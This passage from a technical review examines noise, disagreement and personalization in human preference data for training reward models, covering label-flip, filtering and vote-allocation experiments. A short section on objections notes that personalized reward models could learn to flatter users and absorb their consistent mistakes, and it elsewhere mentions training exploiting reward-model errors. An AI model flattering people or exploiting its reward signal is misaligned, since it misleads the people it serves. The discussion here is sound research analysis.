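Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, asked 20 designers to judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of the pairs. For each designer, the researchers adjusted a separate copy of UIClip, an existing model that scores screen designs, using that designer's choices on 360 pairs, and tested it on 120 others. These personal models were right 60.2% of the time. A pooled model trained on all 20 designers' choices was right 57.5% of the time, despite having 20 times as much data.

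The advantage depended on strength ratings. Personal models trained only on which screen had won were 57.2% accurate. The 120 test pairs came from only 20 prompts, so chance may account for some of the 2.7-point gain.

A follow-up, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), gives a stronger reason for caution. It appears to use the same data, since the agreement statistics match to three decimal places. Its method finds the 100 most similar pairs in the training data and averages other people's choices on them. This correctly predicted 61.1% of a person's choices without using any of that person's own. The earlier personal models did worse even with 360 choices, so the pooled model in the first study was a weak baseline.

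The researchers then asked each new person eight questions, chosen to reveal which earlier participants that person most resembled, and gave those participants more weight. Accuracy rose to 62.1%. This is a much fairer test of personal information because the method was otherwise unchanged, but the gain was about 22 correct predictions out of 2,400.

The table compares these results with those of Bose and colleagues, who tested LoRe on summaries of Reddit posts and on PRISM. All the Reddit and PRISM figures are for new people, whose choices were not used to learn the shared scores.

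| Data and method | Comparisons from each person | Pooled model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| App screens, separate models | 360 | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| App screens, GPT-5 shown 8 relevant examples | 360 to draw on | 57.6% | 58.9% |
| App screens, weighted earlier participants | 8 | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Reddit, LoRe, 2,000 shared training comparisons | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, LoRe, 3,000 shared training comparisons | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
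| PRISM, LoRe | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM, PAL | About 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| PRISM, variational preference learning | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% |

On the Reddit data, LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when both models had 50% more training data. Much of the original lead therefore came from the pooled model's shortage of data rather than from differences in taste. The Reddit data came from the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, in which the researchers agreed about 73% of the time. If annotators agreed about as often on these pairs, a perfect model could reach at least 73% accuracy without being told who was judging, so LoRe's 66.7% doesn't prove that it needed that information. The same applies to the app screens, where no model in the table reached the 62.4% agreement rate.

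The ten-point gain on PRISM is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Four choices are very little evidence about a person, so the gain may have come from LoRe learning better shared scores than the pooled model did. But LoRe's accuracy on new people rose steadily as Bose and colleagues supplied more of each person's choices, so some of the gain came from learning individual preferences. Testing LoRe with everyone's weights set to the average would show how much. PRISM has only one judge per conversation, so it has no agreement rate for comparison.

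Designers could have strong personal tastes even though these gains are modest. If a quarter of their disagreement were due to taste, then by the earlier formula for normally distributed score gaps, telling a perfect model who was judging would raise its accuracy from about 71% to 79%. Models still at 62% could improve a lot by learning more about design in general, as well as about each designer.

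The designers' explanations also point to lasting differences between them. Thirteen of them explained their choices on the 106 most evenly split pairs. Peng and colleagues divided the prompts into random halves and measured how strongly each person stressed readability over visual polish. The scores from the two halves had a typical correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.84 for simple versus complete screens and 0.53 for light versus dark colors. But people may be more consistent in how they explain choices than in how they make them. The thirteen designers also kept 92.7% of their original choices, but they could see what they had chosen, and the experiment with swapped responses showed that people readily defend a choice presented as their own.

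A better test for a product is whether people prefer what a personalized system gives them. Peng and colleagues asked 12 new users to describe their tastes and answer eight comparisons, then had GPT-5.2 generate 16 versions of each screen. Versions picked by the personalized model won 60% of their comparisons against the alternatives, while those picked by an AI judge that had read the user's description won 51%. This result supports the personalized system as a whole, but the model also had other participants' choices to draw on, which the judge did not. The study did not test the same model without the user's eight answers, so it doesn't show how much those answers helped.

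### Why simulated users make personalization look easier

Many experiments replace people with simulated users whose preferences the researchers specify. Bose and colleagues created users who each weighted the scores of ten existing reward models differently. With nine comparisons from each new user, their LoRe method correctly predicted 93.3% of choices in the most varied population, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model.

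These users always make the same choice when shown the same pair. Each one compared only the responses they scored highest and lowest out of eight, which removed most close calls. Their preferences were also weighted sums of a few shared scores, exactly as LoRe assumes. In the retest of chatbot comparisons, people repeated 68% of their choices, which by the earlier bounds would limit even a perfect personalized model to 80% accuracy or less.

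Barreto and colleagues gave each simulated user a fixed like or dislike for 13 features, such as length and the number of adverbs. With ten comparisons per user, their model predicted the user's choices correctly about 70% of the time, while two older language models given the same examples, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance. They also tried adjusting only the last layer of a pooled model for each user, which didn't help. A model that has learned from anonymous choices may have discarded the features on which people differ, so developers may need to keep annotator identities from the start.

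In a further test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of human users. They suggest that their method would gain more with real people, because each reward model had already averaged away many individual differences. That may be true of differences in taste, but each real person's judgments would also vary from one occasion to another, and the averaging had removed that variation too.

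The evidence for online personalization has the same problem. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, simulated students who each asked an AI tutor 24 questions. For each question, the system answered in two of six teaching styles, and the student picked the better answer. The system began with a guess about each student's preferences, based on earlier students, and revised it after every choice. The researchers measured how much worse the displayed answers were than the student's best option, excluding the unavoidable loss from showing two different answers. Their method reduced this loss by 44–48% compared with choosing styles at random.

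Some of that improvement would come from learning which styles students like in general. A language model made the choices in place of real students. The only human check came from two of the researchers, who judged 204 comparisons on the described students' behalf. The model agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, and they agreed with each other 70% of the time, so the model was about as good as a person at guessing what a described student would want.

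*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from real people's questions and written criteria for what each person wanted. An AI model wrote one response to meet the criteria and one to avoid them. Without any information about the person, the best reward model picked the intended response 75.9% of the time in its strongest subject area. It could do so partly because the intended responses were also better in general. Human raters gave them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4.

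Adding ten of the person's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a short list of likely criteria. Raw history may therefore be a poor way to tell a model who is judging. The benchmark can't measure how predictable people are, because nobody chose between the responses and each person contributed only one question.

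### Predicting disagreement without knowing the person

A system often has no history for its user. Knowing that a response will divide people could still be useful, because the system could ask what the user wants, or developers could treat the pair of responses differently in training.

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the average score that annotators would give each response and the variance of those scores. The model assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. If an annotator's scores for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a clear one. Training adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and clear preferences match the annotators' votes.

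Suppose two responses have the same average score and their scores are independent. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the model predicts that almost everyone will call a tie. If each has a standard deviation of 2, it predicts only 14% ties, with 30% of people clearly preferring the first response and 30% the second. An ordinary reward model would give a score gap of zero in both cases.

The researchers tested whether models could detect divided pairs in MultiPref. They measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a pair on which people agree, so guessing scores 0.5. The new model scored 0.615. Ordinary reward models, tested by treating a small score gap as a sign of division, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Their score gaps were about as large for divided pairs as for pairs with broad agreement. The new model predicted individual choices with 66.4%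 accuracy, about the same as the best ordinary model's 66.3%.

A score of 0.615 is still low. The model would put the wrong pair first almost four times in ten, and with 500 test pairs the margin of error is at least 0.05. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicted the full distribution of annotators' ratings did slightly better, at 0.648. Neither version can distinguish disagreement caused by opposing tastes from disagreement caused by annotators wavering.

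An earlier mean-and-variance model by Siththaranjan and colleagues learned only from which response won. In the same test it scored 0.549, and its accuracy fell to 53%. Fang and colleagues say such models struggle because, as described earlier, win rates don't set a scale for the averages and spreads. Zhang and colleagues' fixed boundaries between ties, slight preferences and clear preferences help set a scale, but only if annotators use those labels in the same way. The designers in *DesignPref* used their labels differently, with one choosing the "much better" options for 0.2% of pairs and another for 94%.

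Fang and colleagues set the scale with two quality bars. Suppose the low bar is at −1 and the high bar is at 1. If 84% of people's scores for a response clear the low bar and 16% clear the high one, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

A missing scale can't be the only problem, because doubling every standard deviation would not change which responses look most divisive. Without the bars, the model also produced averages and spreads that were strongly correlated, as if it could not separate quality from disagreement. Adding the bars weakened this correlation.

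It also improved accuracy on RewardBench. A small model trained on MultiPref reached 82.1% with the best set of quality labels, compared with 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model without them and 71.7% for an ordinary reward model. On a benchmark of human votes from Chatbot Arena, the gains were at most a few points, and some versions trained on MultiPref did worse than the ordinary model. AI models supplied the quality labels, so part of the gain on RewardBench may come from those models' knowledge rather than from a better account of human disagreement.

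Fang and colleagues also used the predicted spread to choose among several responses. They lowered a response's score when its spread was large, which led to better choices as judged by a separate reward model. This cautious default suits a system that doesn't know its user, but it would also steer the system away from responses that a minority would love.

### Objections to personalized reward models

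The first worry is privacy, since a personalized model needs a record of which choices came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues reply that the record needs only an arbitrary number for each annotator, not a name. Developers could train the shared features centrally and learn each user's weights on that user's own device. This answer works well for tastes in length or layout, but less well for choices about religion or politics, where the weights could reveal a person's views. A written profile reveals at least as much, but the user can read and correct it.

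Personalization could also encourage flattery. A model that accurately predicts one person's choices will learn that the person likes to hear that they are right. It will also learn the person's consistent mistakes as if they were preferences. If someone never notices false claims about silver, for example, their reward model won't penalize those claims. Pooled models can learn to flatter too, but other people's choices may offset one person's mistakes.

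Developers can limit the damage by personalizing only some features. Barreto and colleagues note that their design makes it easy to add hand-built features for factual accuracy and safety. Giving those features the same weight for everyone would let a user's choices change the tone of an answer but not the standard for accuracy. Choosing which learned features to personalize is harder because they don't come with labels, and one that seems to measure warmth may also measure agreement with the user.

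The last objection is that personalized models will fit noise when people are inconsistent. Someone who wavers on eight close comparisons supplies eight nearly random labels. The PRISM results show that the danger is real, since two of the three personalized methods predicted new people's choices less accurately than the pooled model did.

The usual remedy is to stay close to the pooled model until there is good evidence about the person. LoRe does this by limiting each person's score to a blend of shared scores. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the user's code has less influence on the score when the evidence about their preferences is uncertain. Peng and colleagues gave all eight answers equal weight, but suggest relying more on quick, strong choices and on people who answer similar pairs consistently. Quick choices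 can also be careless, so repeating a few questions would be a safer check.

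## Training experiments that add, remove or average out noise

Researchers can measure how much noisy labels matter by changing the labels and retraining the model. Random errors do little harm until they are very common. Errors that lean in one direction are more dangerous, but few experiments have tested them.

### Flipping labels at random

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30% of comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data. They used four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, all small by today's standards. The table gives the range across the four models.

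| Dataset | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, with labels from an AI model | 93–95% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 92–95% |
| SafeRLHF | 85–94% |
| HH-RLHF | 79–93% |

These percentages make the results look better than they are, because random guessing would also retain a large share of the original accuracy. If a model trained on the original labels is 70% accurate, a coin toss, which is 50% accurate, retains 71% of that. The worst result in the table would then correspond to an accuracy of only 55%.

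Still, most of the models lost little. If someone flips a share q of the labels at random, the first response wins with probability

½ + (1 − 2q)(p − ½)

With q = 0.3, every preference probability moves 60% of the way towards one half but stays on the same side of it.

| Original preference probability | After 30% random flips | Original score gap | Gap after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
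| 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 4.60 | 0.83 |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so with unlimited data, flipping labels wouldn't reduce it. Flipping labels does make the model less confident, and Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5 as they flipped more of them. On UltraFeedback this cut the average calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model had been overconfident.

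Random flips mainly increase the amount of data the model needs. If a fraction q of labels are flipped, establishing which response people prefer on a close call takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels. This is about 6 times as many with 30% flips, 25 times with 40% and 100 times with 45%. A dataset that is large enough for 30% flips may be far too small for 45%.

Adding label noise also does more damage to a finished language model when the noise is already high. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a small model to summarize Reddit posts and hold conversations. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers made 5% to 50% of them wrong. The same reward model judged how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model. Below 30% noise, ten more points of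 noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only at 50%, when the labels were completely random.

Win rates can fall even if the scores still rank responses correctly. Training balances the scores against the penalty for moving away from the starting point, so halving every score gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A language model trained on flipped labels may therefore move in the right direction but not far enough. This is consistent with the study's finding that a stronger penalty generally failed to reduce the harm from noise and sometimes added to it.

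Gao, Alon and Metzler put the noise in real preference data at 20–40%, which would place some datasets near the steep part of the curve. But their range for human annotators, 19–37%, matches the rates at which experts disagreed with each other in the MT-bench study by Zheng and colleagues, and the 37% counts ties as a separate answer. If two people disagree on 19% of pairs, the earlier bounds imply that only 11–19% of labels go against the majority.

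Noise rates can also mean different things in different experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. A random label is correct about half the time, so replacing 50% of labels is roughly like flipping 25%. With 50% of labels replaced, its reward model's score on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

### Errors that favor one kind of response

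Suppose careful readers would all agree on the better response in each pair, but annotators favor longer responses. They always choose the better response when it is longer, but 60% of them choose the worse one when the better one is shorter. If each case makes up half of the data, 30% of the labels are wrong, the same share as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

| | 30% random flips | 30% errors, all favoring length |
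|---|---|---|
| Correct labels when the better response is longer | 70% | 100% |
| Correct labels when the better response is shorter | 70% | 40% |
| Share of pairs on which a model with unlimited data prefers the better response | 100% | 50% |

In the second case, more data only makes the model more certain of the wrong answer.

Gao, Alon and Metzler found no significant difference between three types of noise: labels flipped at random, choices made less predictable when scores were close, and normally distributed errors added to the scores. In each case the better response remained the more likely winner, so none of them resembled a systematic fault such as a preference for length. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested a systematic fault by shifting its graded labels, and RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. However, a shift from "much better" to "better" doesn't change which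 response won, so this fault can be much milder than a preference for length.

Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and warns that reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's errors. Methods designed to resist noise are mostly tested on evenly spread errors, which are easier to handle. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, compares several methods after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of labels. A method could do well at all three levels and still learn to favour longer responses.

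### Discarding the close calls

Some developers leave weak preferences out of training. Meta collected four levels of preference strength for its Llama 3 models but trained only on the two strongest, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested a similar filter on HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model on all the data, used it to estimate the score gap between the two responses in each pair, and trained new reward models on only the pairs with the widest gaps. They then trained a language model with each reward model and used GPT-4 to judge how often the language model's responses beat the dataset's chosen responses.

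| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset | Share of pairs in the wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The filter helped all three models, although for Mistral a random subset also beat the full data by 4.5 points. But the reward models trained on the filtered data were about as accurate as the others on held-out human labels.

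The choice of judge may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues also used GPT-4 to relabel 512 of the training pairs. Its labels matched 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, but fewer than half in the fifth with the narrowest. Removing the pairs with narrow gaps therefore brought the training labels closer to those GPT-4 would give, and GPT-4 then judged the results. These win rates don't show whether people would also prefer the new responses.

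The theoretical argument for the filter also has a gap, because it covers how well one label represents a pair but not how much a model can learn from that pair. The argument is based on the difference between the loss from a single label and the loss from the true preference probability. This error is proportional to the average of (1 − p)², where p is the favorite's probability, so it is smallest when every pair is unanimous. In the experiments, results generally got worse when the filter kept less than 50–60% of the data. The researchers suspect that the model learned an oversimplified preference from the remaining pairs.

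In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a filter for DPO. They split the data in half, trained models on each half, and measured each model's loss on the half it wasn't trained on. A high loss means the label contradicts the model's prediction. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback, where the loss was lower, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, by 9–16% compared with ordinary DPO.

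*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends almost the opposite. Its method keeps only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, and this beat training on the full data in more than 67.5% of cases across four datasets, including UltraFeedback. Negative gaps count as the smallest, so the method first selects the pairs whose labels conflict most with the implicit rewards of the model used for selection, though the paper's mathematical argument assumes that gaps are not negative.

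The conflict might arise from the different kinds of models used for selection. Gao, Li and colleagues used models trained on the rest of the same dataset, so a label that contradicted the models' predictions was unusual for that dataset and perhaps wrong. The other paper typically used a model that had already gone through preference training. A label may contradict such a model's predictions because the model learned faulty preferences, in which case the label would help correct another model with the same fault. Nobody seems to have run both kinds of model on the same pairs and asked people which labels were wrong.

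### Ties, disputed pairs or errors

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used people's votes to identify pairs on which they were closely divided. They drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the range of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was the least accurate.

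They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
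| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The averages are new calculations, and they give weaker support for deliberately choosing pairs with a range of agreement. The set chosen that way did no better overall than the unanimous set, and the random set did best. But the random set had a similar range of agreement, so the results support keeping some harder pairs. They also suggest that a model learns mostly about factual consistency from clear pairs, and more about coherence and relevance from mixed ones.

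These results contradict the filtering results less than they seem to. Training on low-agreement pairs alone produced a poor model. The unanimous pairs did not give the highest accuracy, just as Lin and colleagues' filter did worse when it removed too much. It is still unclear whether filters help by removing ties, disputed pairs or errors.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on this in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, averaged the models' score differences between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and sorted the pairs by this average. Then they trained a new model on each tenth of the sorted data.

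| Part of the data | Average gap | Accuracy on held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Negative | Below 50% |
| Next 20% | Near zero | About 50% |
| Next 50% | Positive | Above 50% |
| Top 10% | Largest | Above 50%, but not the highest |

A model trained on the lowest fifth of the data scored below 50% accuracy, the level expected from labels on perfect ties, which would teach it nothing. After the researchers flipped the labels in that fifth, it trained a model about as well as ordinary data did. They conclude that the original labels are incorrect. In a held-out set, GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of labels in the lowest group, compared with 54% where the gap was near zero and 96% in the highest group.

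But minority votes would produce the same pattern without anyone making a mistake. If 80% of people preferred the same response in every pair, a fifth of the labels would record the less popular choice, and a good reward model would give all of them a negative gap. Training on those labels alone would teach a model the reverse of the majority's preferences, and flipping the labels would correct this. The experiment can identify labels that go against the majority, but it can't distinguish mistakes from unusual tastes. HH-RLHF also mixes labels collected under two sets of instructions, so a model that has learned to reward helpfulness may give a negative gap to a label that favors the more harmless response.

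Automatic label correction can remove real disagreement as well as errors. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a summarization dataset because they conflicted with a model's predictions. DPO models trained on these labels had higher win rates. But if many of the flipped labels were minority votes, flipping them would make an 80–20 split look unanimous.

Filters on HH-RLHF probably help largely by removing labels that contradict those of similar pairs, rather than by removing ties. Even the filter of Lin and colleagues, which ignores the sign of the reward gap, may remove many of these labels. Their first reward model had trained on the same labels, and memorizing a contradictory label pulls its gap from negative towards zero. This would explain why training on the narrow-gap pairs alone gave an accuracy below 50%. Gooding and Mansoor's low-agreement set was different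 because it favored pairs with many votes, where a single careless vote has little effect. The model trained on it still improved, but more slowly than the others, as one would expect if the responses in each pair were close in quality.

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that labeling errors are not the main problem, because flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. But those pairs probably included ties and correct labels as well as errors, so flipping them all would have introduced new errors while correcting others. They also ran this test on a small dataset known for its quality, not on UltraFeedback, where hard pairs did more harm and other researchers had found mislabeled examples. They instead suggest that hard pairs are too difficult for small models to learn. The share of the data that was best to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for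 one with 14 billion. If the trend continues, filters tuned on small models would discard too much data when developers train large ones.

Filters based on reward-score gaps probably leave most disputed pairs in place, since ordinary reward models don't give those pairs noticeably smaller gaps than other pairs. Removing disputed pairs reliably would take several votes on each pair, and those votes would be more useful as evidence about people's tastes than for filtering.

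Larger data-cleaning efforts change too many things at once to isolate the effect of noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding pairs checked by a mix of human and automatic methods brought steady gains. The checks could have removed errors, ties or repetitive examples.

### Test labels with the same errors

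A model can score higher on held-out labels by learning annotators' mistakes. In the length example, a model that always picks the longer response matches 80% of new labels from the same annotators, while one that always picks the better response matches only 70%.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this in HH-RLHF. On the original test labels, ordinary training reached a higher peak accuracy than their methods for reducing noise. That advantage disappeared when they relabeled the test set with GPT-4. It also disappeared when they kept only the test pairs on which GPT-4 agreed with the original label.

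The researchers then used GPT-4-turbo to compare finished language models on 100 harmful prompts and 100 requests for help. On the harmful prompts, a model trained after flipping the most doubtful labels won 66 comparisons against one trained the ordinary way and lost 10. On the requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4's judgments, which makes this better evidence than an AI judge alone. The difference between the two sets of results suggests that many of the doubtful labels concerned safety, where HH-RLHF's two sets of instructions conflict most.

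### Keeping ties and degrees of preference

Developers can also keep close calls and label them more precisely. If they label a preference for the first response 1 and a preference for the second 0, they can label a tie ½. The loss for a tie is then the average of the losses for the two possible choices, which pulls the gap between the two responses' scores towards zero. Kaufmann and colleagues counted ties in 26% of MultiPref's annotations and excluded them from both training and testing.

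Liu and colleagues tested finer labels on about 80,000 comparisons. They used an existing reward model to estimate a preference probability for each pair, then generated four kinds of label from that probability. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five training runs.

| Label | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Choice with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
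| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On new pairs from the training dataset, the four kinds of label gave almost the same accuracy, within 0.6 points for each model.

The simulated annotators were unrealistically good. If 80% of people prefer the first response, a forced-choice label favors the second 20% of the time. When ties are allowed, the simulated label favors the first response 60% of the time and is a tie the other 40%. This gives the correct average if a tie counts as half, but the label never favors the less popular response. Real people sometimes favor that response even when they can choose a tie, so the gain of about 3.5 points from adding ties is probably too high.

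Annotators also need to agree on what graded labels mean. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Developers could then train on that number, but annotators would have to predict other people's choices when they may only know their own.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Sets with 25% to 75% ties raised accuracy on new pairs by 0.4 to 1.7 points compared with no ties, while some RewardBench results improved and others worsened. Ties improved the models' confidence estimates more than their accuracy. With 25% ties, log loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for the Llama model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for the Gemma model. Training on ties alone failed because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

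Developers can make soft labels without more work from annotators. Wang and colleagues replaced each label with a probability based on the average gap between the scores their ten reward models gave the two responses. The resulting language model beat the ordinary one by 69 to 7 on harmful prompts and by 24 to 16 on requests for help. This method can smooth out chance errors, but any bias that all ten models share carries over into the new labels.

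### Majority labels or every vote

When several people have judged a pair, developers can train on the majority label or treat each vote as a separate example. Zhang and colleagues tried both and tested the models on individual votes.

| Data and type of reward model | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry | 68.3% | 67.8% |

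Each test set had only 500 pairs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. For HelpSteer2 models that predicted ratings, combining the annotators' ratings did slightly worse than using each rating separately (66.9% compared with 67.5%).

In theory, training on majority labels and training on every vote should produce models with similar accuracy but different confidence, because a majority vote makes preference probabilities more extreme without changing which response is ahead. As expected, the model trained on majority labels was more confident. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, it gave the response it ranked higher a 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on every vote. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Training on every vote is therefore better when developers need realistic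 probabilities, though it did not help the model recognize divided pairs.

### More pairs or more votes on each

A developer who can afford 30,000 votes could label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. When two responses have nearly equal scores, the majority of three votes provides 2.25 times as much information about the score gap as a single vote, but requires three times as many votes. Training on the three votes separately preserves the information that the majority discards, but votes on three different pairs provide about as much information and cover a wider range of responses. One vote per pair should therefore usually produce a better reward model. Repeated votes make more sense if new responses are expensive to produce, or if the model would otherwise memorize individual errors.

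Few experiments have directly tested whether it is better to label more preference pairs or to collect more labels per pair. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) ran a related simulation on labels for emotions and dialogue. Spreading a fixed labeling budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings, 14 of them with statistical significance. The second additional label on an item improved predictions only 32–38% as much as the first. Forced choices between long responses are noisier than many other labels, so a second additional label might help more there.

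When developers evaluate finished models, the best way to split votes between more prompts and repeat votes on the same prompt depends on what they measure. Suppose they want to know how often one chatbot beats another, and its chance of winning averages 55% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One vote on each of 600 prompts gives a typical error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 points for five votes on each of 120 prompts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found, using real ratings, that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

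*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from simulations based on seven datasets. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison between two AI models more reproducible. The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. A win rate averages over prompts, so chance variation in single votes cancels out. A measure of how closely a model matches the spread of opinion on each item needs a good estimate for every item, and that takes more than one vote per item.

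The best number of raters per item also depends on how consistent each rater's habits are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated raters whose tendencies carried over from one item to the next, such as a person who is always strict. For one error measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset about toxic language. It also raised the total budget needed for a significant result. An evaluation that relies on a few prolific raters can therefore look more precise than it is, because their habits don't cancel out over many items.

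## What the noise does to the value of human preference data

Random errors in labels mostly raise the number of comparisons a developer needs. How much these errors matter therefore depends on the price of each extra comparison and how much it improves the model. That improvement shrinks quickly as the dataset grows, while a human comparison still costs at least a hundred times as much as one from an AI model.

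### Diminishing returns from more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how much M comparisons can improve a language model. The answer also depends on K, a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. The achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

The formula comes from picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, the best of N responses is on average this far above the mean:

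| Responses to choose from, N | Quality of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons, M, helps less than the one before. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so even if they revealed the exact quality of each response, a developer could do no better than pick the best of 2M draws. K, the limit on how far training can move the model, allows about as much improvement as picking the best of e^K responses, or about 150 when K = 5. When K is smaller than log M, extra comparisons don't help until the developer raises K. When log M is smaller, moving the model further mostly exploits errors in the reward model.

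Noise changes the size of the gain but not the shape of the curve. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to compare each of 775 responses with every other. Each response's share of wins is then based on 774 comparisons, so it is fairly reliable even if single votes are not. The best of 775 draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.8 for the best of 600,000.

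Under the simpler formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 11%. The increase is larger if comparisons on one prompt reveal little about others. If a response is relevant to only one prompt in a thousand, the paper's fuller formula gives an increase of about 25%. New comparisons are therefore worth more on subjects that the existing data don't cover.

The derivation assumes that comparing one response reveals nothing about the quality of any other. In real reward models, what the model learns about one response also affects how it scores similar ones, so Aouad and colleagues tested the formula. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The table shows how well four curves fitted the results for the smallest model (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit).

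| Gain grows with | R², noiseless labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. By the earlier approximation, two annotators with this much noise would agree 58% of the time, like the designers in *TASTE*. The curve kept its shape but fit less closely. Each fit used only ten models, too few to distinguish the first two rows, but both rows imply rapidly diminishing returns. The noise could still have done harm despite a good fit, because R² measures the shape of the curve and not its height.

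This experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. The errors were random and independent, so the results don't cover opposing tastes or mistakes that many annotators share. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Fifteen million votes without better predictions of taste

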